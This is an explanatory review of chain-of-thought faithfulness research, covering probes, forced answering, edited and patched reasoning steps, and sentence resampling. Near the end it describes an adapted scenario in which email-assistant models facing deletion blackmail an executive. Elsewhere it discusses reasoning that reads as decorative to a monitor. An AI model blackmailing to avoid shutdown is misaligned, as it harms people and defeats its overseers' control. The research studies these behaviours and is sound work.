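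According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. That wording is too strong, because the most confident responses still had roughly half as many per step as the rest. The evidence on timing within a response is also mixed. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the number of steps counted.

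In some cases, the text and the probe's prediction changed together. For example, when R1 was asked what a line of Python 3 would print, it first leaned towards the Python 2 answer. At step 38 it wrote that the two versions differ, and the probe's prediction switched along with the text.

The researchers also used the probe to stop the reasoning early and took its prediction as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of R1's tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively.) Much of the text was therefore not needed to get the answer, even on the harder questions.

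### The sentence where confidence jumps

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering after every sentence to look for the point where the answer settles. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on two sets of mathematics problems, on logic puzzles and on GPQA-Diamond. After the first $i$ sentences of the reasoning, they closed it and added "Therefore, the final answer is". Writing $X_i$ for the resulting text, they scored the step by the probability of the likeliest next token:

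$$p_i = \max_v P(v \mid X_i), \qquad \Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\; \Delta_i$$

The sentence $i^*$ with the largest rise is the commitment boundary. (An appendix instead treats $p_i$ as the probability of the final answer's first token, which amounts to the same thing once the model has settled.)

They called a step a guess if $p_i$ passed the midpoint between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence with the full reasoning. They called a guess that matched the final answer a final guess, and any other a mid-guess. They dropped every trace in which the model was already right without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5.

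Confidence mostly rose suddenly rather than gradually. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS 20B on mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after only 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for Gemma, compared with 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint in every trace.

The text before the boundary was often exploratory. Many traces contained one or more mid-guesses, and these traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). When GPT-OSS attempted the same problem several times, it tended to try the same wrong answers.

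After the boundary, the models often kept checking and hedging. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often as before. This comparison is within responses, whereas Boppana and colleagues compared confident responses with less confident ones, so both results can hold. But "wait" is not a reliable sign to a monitor that the answer is still open.

Computing the boundary takes a separate forced answer for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe to recognise final guesses while the model writes. Stopping GPT-OSS at the first recognised guess saved 39% of its tokens on mathematics problems and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five recognised guesses in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The largest median saving for any model and dataset was 55%. On logic puzzles, the probe saved GPT-OSS only 6% of its tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

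### Idle after the boundary, not before it

Suppose a model solving the pens problem writes "3 x 8 = 24. 24 - 5 = 19. Let me check: 19 + 5 = 24, so that's right." Its confidence in 19 would probably jump at the second sentence. Deleting the check would leave the answer at 19, but this wouldn't show whether the model used the 24, because the 24 is still there when it answers. The position of the jump also doesn't show which step mattered most, because the first sentence may hardly raise the model's confidence in 19 even if the second depends on it entirely.

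Scalena and colleagues kept only traces from problems that the model could not solve without the earlier text, so that text clearly contributed to the answer. They also changed numbers at random in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed the later text, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary and left the earlier text intact, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs.

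This comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. The model could still find its answer in the intact earlier text, but when the earlier text was damaged, it had no later text to recover from. The numbers changed before the boundary could also have included the answer, if the boundary sentence stated it.

The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, but altering that text could still change the answer. When the researchers changed half the numbers after the boundary, the answer changed in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later text may also have other functions, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

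### When the signal follows the answer's own token

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about idle text in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks using a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. They counted a model as committed when the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. At each step, they compared this with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% across models and benchmarks.

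Of the 168,302 mismatches they detected, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which they interpret as text written after the model has settled on an answer. But the criterion requires only a mismatch and a change of less than 0.02 in the answer's probability, so it also includes steps where that probability stays near zero. About 85% of these steps came from responses in which the internal signal did not lead the text by two or more steps. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how much reasoning the model writes after settling on an answer.

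Their interventions are more convincing. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut a trace at a step that met only this criterion than when they cut it at a random step. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

Another problem with the logit lens, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that it may track the answer's token instead of the model's knowledge of the solution. In one solution, Qwen2.5-14B used an inequality to show that an expression is at least 16. The probability of the correct answer was 0 at that line and rose to 1 at the next, "Therefore, the minimum value is 16."

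### The next candidate or the final answer?

The same doubt applies to trained probes. Just before a model writes "19", its activations must contain the information that produces "19". A probe trained to predict the final answer could succeed at that point by detecting the next word, whether or not the answer had settled earlier.

Han and colleagues separated the two possibilities with emission-controlled probing. They used the puzzles mentioned earlier, in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so the wording does not reveal the answer. They took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate in Qwen3.5-4B's correct solutions, using only cases where the model had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes of the same kind at these tokens, one to identify the candidate about to appear and one to identify the final answer.

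| Model and task | Next candidate (%) | Chance (%) | Final answer (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 96.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, puzzles | 86.7 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5 | 21.1 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

The chance levels differ because the next candidate here is always a wrong one. With $K$ candidates, a probe that only learned to avoid the right answer would score $1/(K-1)$ on the next candidate, instead of $1/K$. The researchers' measure, the emission gap, takes this into account:

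$$\Delta_{\text{emit}} = \left[\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\right]$$

where $M$ is the next candidate and $F$ is the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B on the puzzles it is about 0.70. The logical deduction result is weaker evidence, because too few responses met the original condition and the researchers had to include tokens that came after the model had named the answer.

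The probe's accuracy for the final answer also rose just before the model stated that answer and fell just after. It was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 85.7% one token before, and 38.9% two tokens after. If the probe had been detecting a settled decision, its accuracy should not have fallen after the model stated the answer.

The 22.1% score could also mean that the probe was bad at detecting final answers. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. The probe detected this signal 97.5% of the time at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength. The model may still represent its final answer more weakly than the added signal, or in a form that the probe can't use.

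### A setting where the final answer wins

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU questions and used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23.0. Even before the model referred to any option by letter, the final-answer probe was 40.2 points above its baseline. This probe tracked the model's choice rather than the correct answer, since on the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%.

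The result supports Boppana and colleagues on questions like theirs, where the final answer can be readable well before the model writes it. But the difference in points does not directly compare how much information the model holds, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next option keeps changing.

Nobody knows yet why the two experiments disagree, because they differed in model, task, positions and probe. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but on the puzzles the new probe did not learn to identify the next candidate reliably, so they could not make a valid comparison.

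Their interventions were also inconclusive. They first tried to steer the model's activations towards another candidate. As a check, they steered at the point where the model states its answer, and this changed none of 400 answers. A method that fails even there can't show whether an earlier state matters, so they drew no conclusion from it.

They then replaced the activations just before the model named one candidate answer with those from just before it named another. The model named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the activations came from a random position, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. The test was exploratory, and the change in which candidate the model named is nearly inevitable because those activations have to produce the next word. The results are therefore at most weak evidence that naming a candidate and choosing one are separate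 processes.

### Controls for a claim about timing

To say that a model had settled on its answer by a certain point, a study needs more than an accurate probe. Han and colleagues recommend most of these checks:

- Train a second probe at the same tokens to identify the next candidate, and judge each probe against its own chance level.
- Repeat the test with shuffled labels and at unrelated positions. On a smaller version of R1, shuffled labels gave 42.6% where chance was a third, probably because models tend to discuss options in order. The researchers did not count that experiment as evidence.
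- Compare the probe with a prediction from the text alone, and report how often a monitor abstains as well as how often it is wrong.
- Before reporting that an answer is absent, confirm that the probe trained properly and can find a planted signal.
- Choose the layer and the thresholds before looking at the test results.
- Intervene on the early state and check whether the final answer changes, using a method that has already changed answers at a point where the model is certainly using them.

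## Changing a written step to see whether the answer follows

Changing the 24 in the pens solution to 26 tests whether the model uses that number to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues made this kind of edit a standard test in 2023. They ran it and three other tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning was short, averaging four sentences.

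Each test checks for a different way in which the reasoning could mislead a reader:

- Early answering: force an answer after each sentence, to see how much of the text the model needed.
- Added mistakes: have another model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, and let the original model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model may be ignoring its text.
- Filler text: put dots in place of the reasoning, to see whether the extra passes alone improve accuracy.
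- Paraphrase: have another model reword the opening sentences without seeing the question, and let the original model continue. If accuracy drops, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader can't see.

Giving the model dots in place of reasoning did not improve its accuracy, and rewording the reasoning made almost no difference. The other two tests, cutting the reasoning short and adding a mistake to it, gave very different results on different questions. To summarise these results, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning the model kept, and measured the area above the curve. An area of 0 means that no cut or mistake ever changed the answer.

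| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer while barely improving accuracy. A model can evidently use text that doesn't help it.

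One of the paper's examples shows how the multiple-choice format can hide an effect. In an imaginary population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The question asks what share of everyone owns at least four, which is 7.2%. The added mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model worked out 6%. Because 6% was not an option, the model chose 4.67%, although the original answer of 7.2% was closer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

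### A score for each step

Lanham and colleagues reported one figure per set of questions, but Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, wanted one for each sentence. They add a random amount between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a sentence, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers. They then stop the text at that point, append "The final result is", and measure the probability the model gives to $y^*$, its answer after the full reasoning.

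They do this once with the preceding sentences intact and once with the numbers in those sentences altered too. Let $S_x(c)$ be the probability of $y^*$, where $x$ is 1 for the original sentence and 0 for the altered one, and $c$ is 1 for intact preceding text and 0 for altered text. The true-thinking score of a sentence $s$ is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|S_1(1) - S_0(1)| + |S_1(0) - S_0(0)|\,\Big)$$

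Each difference is a treatment effect, as in a drug trial, equal to the outcome with the sentence minus the outcome without it. The first shows whether the model needs the sentence when everything before it is correct. The second shows whether the sentence can lead the model to its answer when the earlier text supports a different one.

This example uses invented probabilities to test the sentence "24 - 5 = 19" in the pens problem. After "3 x 8 = 24", the model gives 19 a probability of 0.98 with the original sentence and 0.58 with "24 - 5 = 21", so the effect is 0.40. When the earlier step is changed to "3 x 8 = 26", the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, so the effect is 0.80. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.60.

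Real scores are mostly far lower. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, only 6.4% of steps on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations.

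That last finding is a reason to doubt the label. The score depends on what the model would answer if it stopped right after the sentence, so it has the same weakness as the jump in confidence that Scalena and colleagues measured. A step such as "3 x 8 = 24" may score close to zero even if the next sentence depends on it. Low-scoring steps therefore include some that help produce the answer later as well as some that have no effect on it.

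To support their reading, Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions. The model kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This shows that the model can answer without the low-scoring steps once the rest has been written. But deleting "3 x 8 = 24" from the pens solution would still leave its result, 24, in "24 - 5 = 19".

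### Do late steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that the last part of a chain has little influence. They tested DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on matching brackets (Dyck-n), following invented rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus" (PrOntoQA), and school arithmetic (GSM8K). They corrupted one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", removed everything after it and measured how far the correct answer was still ahead of its nearest rival:

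$$\text{LD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{correct}} - \ell_{\text{rival}}}{S}, \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

Here $\ell$ is the raw score the model gives an answer's first token, and $S$ is the typical spread of that model's scores, included so that different models can be compared. An NLDD (normalized logit difference decay) of 0 means the corruption made no difference, and 100 means it eliminated the lead.

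They call the step with the highest average NLDD the reasoning horizon, and put it at 70–85% of the chain's length. Their own table of results is less tidy:

| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama | DeepSeek | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of these nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, two of the three models peaked at the last step, so there were no later steps that could be idle.

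Zhao and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, with later steps scoring higher on average. But both studies cut the text after the altered step and found the strongest effects in the later part of the chain. Most likely, measured influence rises until the model can give the answer, then falls for later text. That would fit the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues found. The idle share of a chain would then depend on how long the model keeps writing once it has its answer, so it would vary across tasks.

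The cutting also makes low scores ambiguous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low NLDD may mean that the model didn't rely on the step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

Ye and colleagues' strangest result is Gemma's average NLDD of −52.5 on PrOntoQA, where it answered 99% of questions correctly. Corrupting a step and removing the steps after it made Gemma more confident in the right answer, on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma bypasses its reasoning on this task. But the score should have been near zero if Gemma had ignored the text, so the text seems to have influenced its confidence, though in the opposite direction from what the test was looking for.

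Altering one step usually does very little if the rest of the chain stays in place. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step, or replacing its activations with an average from other contexts, had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

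### When the model corrects the edit

An answer can also stay the same because the model detects the error and corrects it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine reasoning models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They altered each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had the model continue eight times from each point. Some of the seven types of alteration were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

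The models nearly always recovered, meaning most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The researchers had kept only problems that all nine models could solve, so a model that discarded the altered text could usually work out the answer again.

The recovery is often visible in the text. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right." In unaltered reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply right after an alteration and returned to normal within about five sentences. In eight of the nine models, recovering from a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer.

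Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, and it halved the share of sentences expressing doubt in what the model wrote next, to 7.6%. Most models also wrote much less. Lanham and colleagues had treated a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing as a possible sign of information hidden in the wording. von Recum and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the model continues in the more assured style of the reworded text and checks itself less. They did not isolate this cause on the mathematics problems. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised the recovery rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 20.5 points after an unrelated passage.

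Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, had GPT-OSS 20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. They inserted an error into one step, let the model continue, and sorted the continuations by what the model did. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did | Example | By hand (%) | By model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and fixed it | "112 + 100 = 812? Wait, 112 + 100 = 212" | 73.3 | 66.6 |
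| Followed the error to a wrong sum | 252 + 175 came to 827 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added a needless step that cancelled the error | 252 + 175 became 252 + 500 - 325 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Worked with the error, then gave the correct sum anyway | 598 + 3 = 601, "So the sum is 901?" | 13.3 | 6.0 |

In the hand-labelled sample, the final sum stayed correct in 58 of 60 cases. In 44 of those cases, the model wrote that the step was wrong and redid it, so it must have processed the step. Someone comparing only final answers would still conclude that GPT-OSS hardly uses its reasoning. Kang and colleagues therefore object to Lanham's measure, because following an error and correcting it both suggest that the model is working from its text, but only following the error changes the answer.

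The corrections don't prove this either. A model that already had the right sum could detect the error by comparing the step with that sum, then write a correction to match. Something like that almost certainly happened in the last row of the table, because 901 does not follow from anything in the altered working.

### Patching a step while the text stays the same

Activation patching, which Kudo and colleagues used on short equations, offers a way to change a step without visibly changing the text. In September 2026, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied this to steps that a model had written itself. They compared patches with text edits on the same problems, using Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Each problem gives a list of facts about invented words and asks the model to follow a chain of two to six links, or hops. Because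 the words are invented, the model cannot know the answer from training. A short problem of this kind might contain these facts, along with others that play no part:

- The mip of Dorvex is Grunkum.
- The sal of Grunkum is Plethin.
- The sal of Vostrel is Quandil.

When asked for the sal of the mip of Dorvex, the model writes "Step 1: Grunkum. Step 2: Plethin. Answer: Plethin." To test step 1, the researchers prepare a second list in which the mip of Dorvex is Vostrel, which changes the answer to Quandil. The original list also says that the sal of Vostrel is Quandil, so the model can look it up there.

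For the text edit, they replace "Grunkum" with "Vostrel" in the model's reasoning, delete everything after it and let the model continue. The patch takes more steps:

1. Give the model the second list and let it write "Step 1: Vostrel".
2. Save the residual stream activations at the tokens of "Vostrel", at one layer.
3. Go back to the original list and the original text, and replace the activations at "Grunkum" with the saved ones.
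4. Let the model continue, always taking the likeliest next token.

The text still reads "Step 1: Grunkum" throughout. In both tests, the model counts as using the step only if its answer changes to Quandil. If it still answers Plethin, the intervention had no effect. Any other answer counts as a disruption. This is stricter than checking for any change in the answer, because damaged activations can easily produce a wrong answer but will rarely produce the predicted one.

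The researchers built 250 problems and 1,000 altered lists, one for every step. They used only the problems that a model had answered correctly in the required format, which left 224 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Intervention | Predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Text edit | 88.2 |
| Patch at the written step, layer 8 | 76.9 |
| Same activations patched at a random position | 11.3 |
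| Patch at the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0 |

Most of the written steps therefore carried information that the model used, and the effect depended on patching the right place. The patch worked in early and middle layers but not by layer 20 of 36. Presumably the model had already copied the name to later token positions in the lower layers.

Patching the step reached about 93% of the 83% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane treat as a ceiling, based on their rounded figures (76.9 divided by 83). They report about 96%, but even layer 4, where the patch succeeded in 78.3% of cases, gives only 94%. The 83% is also not a real ceiling, since text edits reached 88.2%.

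For Qwen3-4B, the patch succeeded in 75% to 79% of cases at every chain length. For Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded in 68.4% of cases at 2 hops and only 29.7% at 6. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's reasoning turns into narration as problems get harder.

That is one possible explanation. But text edits succeeded only 9 to 19 points more often than patches in this model, which puts them below 50% at 6 hops. Even a visible change therefore failed to produce the predicted answer in about half of these cases or more. Perhaps the small model made mistakes in the remaining lookups. The mix of steps also changes with chain length. In the last step, the model only has to copy the answer, and this step makes up half of all steps at 2 hops but a sixth at 6. Separate results for each step position would help decide between these explanations.

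### Why an edit can succeed where a patch fails

When the researchers compared the two tests case by case for Qwen3-4B, 111 steps passed only the text edit and 14 passed only the patch. They conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, by 11.4 percentage points overall.

They reason that an edit leaves the model with text that contradicts the list of facts, and that the model may continue from the name it has just read. In an ordinary run, the same model might get part of the answer straight from the list. The gap was 20.2 points at 2 hops and 6.6 at 6, which fits this account because a short chain is the easiest to follow without written steps.

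But the patch may also understate how much the model uses the step. Editing the text changes the name at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 changes only that layer's output and what is computed from it. The lower layers at that position still represent "Grunkum", and the model can still use it when processing later tokens. If the two names have different numbers of tokens, the patch also covers only part of the name. These limits could matter most when the model has to copy a name exactly, as it does in half of the steps at 2 hops. The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from each cause, so it is better to treat 76.9% and 88.2% as two estimates than to assume the first is correct and the second is too high.

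### When the edit changes the process

A text edit can also understate how much a model uses a step. Kang and colleagues found this with GPT-OSS 20B, in solutions such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546" for 111 + 435. They changed the second 511 to 611 and looked only at the next result, which should change from 541 to 641 if the model calculates it from the numbers just before it. The model made the corresponding change in 21.1% of 256 problems.

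The solution contains 511 twice, and the edit changed only the first copy, so the two disagreed. This edit produced the predicted result in 9.4% of cases, which on its own suggests that the model seldom uses the written 511, but changing both copies produced it in 100%. The reasoning also states the sum twice at the end. Changing only the second statement never altered the answer, while changing both altered it in 99.2% of cases.

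To see what the model does when the copies disagree, Kang and colleagues recorded its attention (how much it drew on each earlier token) in 20 other additions that they had not edited. When they imposed this normal pattern on the edited problems, the model wrote the predicted number in 73.3% of cases instead of 21.1%. Imposing attention patterns from edited additions gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not raise the figure by itself. The model apparently uses the second 511 in ordinary runs, and uses it less when it conflicts with the rest of the text. The edit itself was largely responsible for the low score in the first test.

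Patching the number at different layers supported the same conclusion. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly produced the predicted number, while earlier and later ones mostly produced the original. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so a change made after that check goes undetected. Here a patch in the middle layers changed the result more often than a text edit did, the reverse of what Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found. A text edit can therefore underestimate how much a model uses a step whenever the model has something to check the step against, so it is not a safe upper bound.

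Zhao and colleagues found a similar link between a model's attention to a step and its use of that step. They computed a direction in the activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. When the model had ignored an altered step, they shifted that step's activations along this direction. At the most responsive layer, the shift made the 7-billion-parameter model abandon its correct answer in 55.0% of cases on one set of competition problems, compared with 4.0% for a shift in a random direction. Attention to the shifted step rose by 193% on average across layers.

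Kang and colleagues ran the frozen-attention test on one step of one simple task, and most other steps showed the effect less clearly. Their result still suggests that changing every copy of a number, not just one, is an easy way to improve text edits.

Another problem with these tests is that the model would probably not have written the altered text, even when the edits are consistent. Lanham's mistakes came from a different model, and Zhao's from random numbers. In von Recum's study, the model sometimes wrote "Wait" before accepting even a correct step from another model. A model's reaction to text it didn't write may be weak evidence of how it treats its own. Patching partly avoids this, because the activations come from the model's own run on a slightly different problem. Resampling addresses it more directly, because the model writes the alternative step itself.

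## Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence

A reasoning model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce a different chain of thought on every run and sometimes a different answer. A sentence in one chain of thought may look decisive even though most other runs reach the same answer without it.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to test whether a sentence affects the answer. They cut a trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times, then cut it just after the sentence and did the same. The model is free to write something else at that point in the first set of continuations, while the second set keeps the original sentence. If both sets contain the same mix of answers, the sentence made no difference on average.

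### Two measures of importance

Let $S_i$ be the sentence under test and $T_i$ the sentence that the model writes in its place. $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer when the model continues after $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer when it continues from just before. The resampling importance of the sentence is

$$\text{importance}_r(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i}) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}[\,p \,\|\, q\,] = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

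The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made the right answer more or less likely.

This measure has a problem with near-copies. If the model loses the sentence "Giving pens away means subtracting" and writes "So I need to take some away" instead, the run reveals nothing about what would happen without the idea. Bogdan and colleagues therefore defined counterfactual importance, which keeps only the replacements that differ in meaning:

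$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

To compare the meanings of two sentences, they used a small language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computed the cosine between the two lists. They counted the sentences as different if the cosine was below 0.8, the median in their data.

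The following example uses invented numbers. A model works on the pens problem and sometimes adds the 5 pens by mistake, which gives 29.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 19 | Answer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Giving pens away means subtracting" | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Without it, all replacements | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Without it, replacement means the same | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Without it, replacement means something else | 40 | 24 | 16 |

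Using all 100 replacements, the share of correct answers drops from 90% to 78%, and the resampling importance is

$$0.78 \ln \frac{0.78}{0.90} + 0.22 \ln \frac{0.22}{0.10} \approx 0.06$$

Among the 40 replacements that mean something else, only 60% lead to 19. The counterfactual importance is

$$0.60 \ln \frac{0.60}{0.90} + 0.40 \ln \frac{0.40}{0.10} \approx 0.31$$

The 60 near-copies had hidden most of the effect. If near-copies lead to the same answers as the original sentence, they can only pull the two distributions closer together, sampling noise aside. Resampling importance should therefore underestimate sentences that keep coming back in similar form, although an appendix to the paper suggests it may overestimate them.

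### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from the MATH benchmark and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that its answers would vary enough to measure. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. They left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

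A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, had the highest counterfactual importance. Recalled facts and calculations scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. A smaller model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern for plans, expressions of uncertainty, facts and calculations on the same ten problems. With forced answering on the 14-billion-parameter model, calculations ranked highest instead.

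One trace shows how the rankings can differ. The problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit starts with a zero in binary. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. That sentence had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Forced answering did not detect its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion and could not give the right answer immediately.

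A calculation can score low even if the model used its result, because once the reasoning has set up 3 times 8, nearly every resampled continuation will write 24 again. Bogdan and colleagues similarly note that earlier statements may predetermine the calculations. Discarding near-copies helps little, because hardly any other replacements remain. Resampling is good at finding places where the reasoning could have gone another way, but to find out whether the model uses the 24, a researcher has to change it.

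The ranking of sentence types may also not be general. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* scores each step by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{with the step}) - P(\text{original answer} \mid \text{before the step})$$

Unlike KL divergence, this measure can be positive or negative. When Qwen3-1.7B ran in its thinking mode and answered correctly, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the steps that most often had a clear effect. The high ranking of calculations conflicts with the results in *Thought Anchors*, but here the model was much smaller, the steps were paragraphs instead of sentences, and the measure does not discard near-copies. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

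Averages by sentence type also hide large differences between similar sentences. In one geometry solution, a sentence about a possible error in the model's problem setup did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. A later sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A uncovered a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

### When a deleted idea comes back

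A model that loses "Giving pens away means subtracting" may write something unrelated and then decide to subtract three sentences later. Counterfactual importance treats this as a continuation without the idea, although the idea was there when the model answered. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, dealt with this by deleting repeatedly:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
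2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, go to that position and resample again.
4. Stop when no close match appears.

The number of rounds that the content survives is its resilience. To measure its effect, they kept only continuations in which nothing similar appeared anywhere:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \,\|\, p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

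Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. A model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and resampled every sentence 100 times. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

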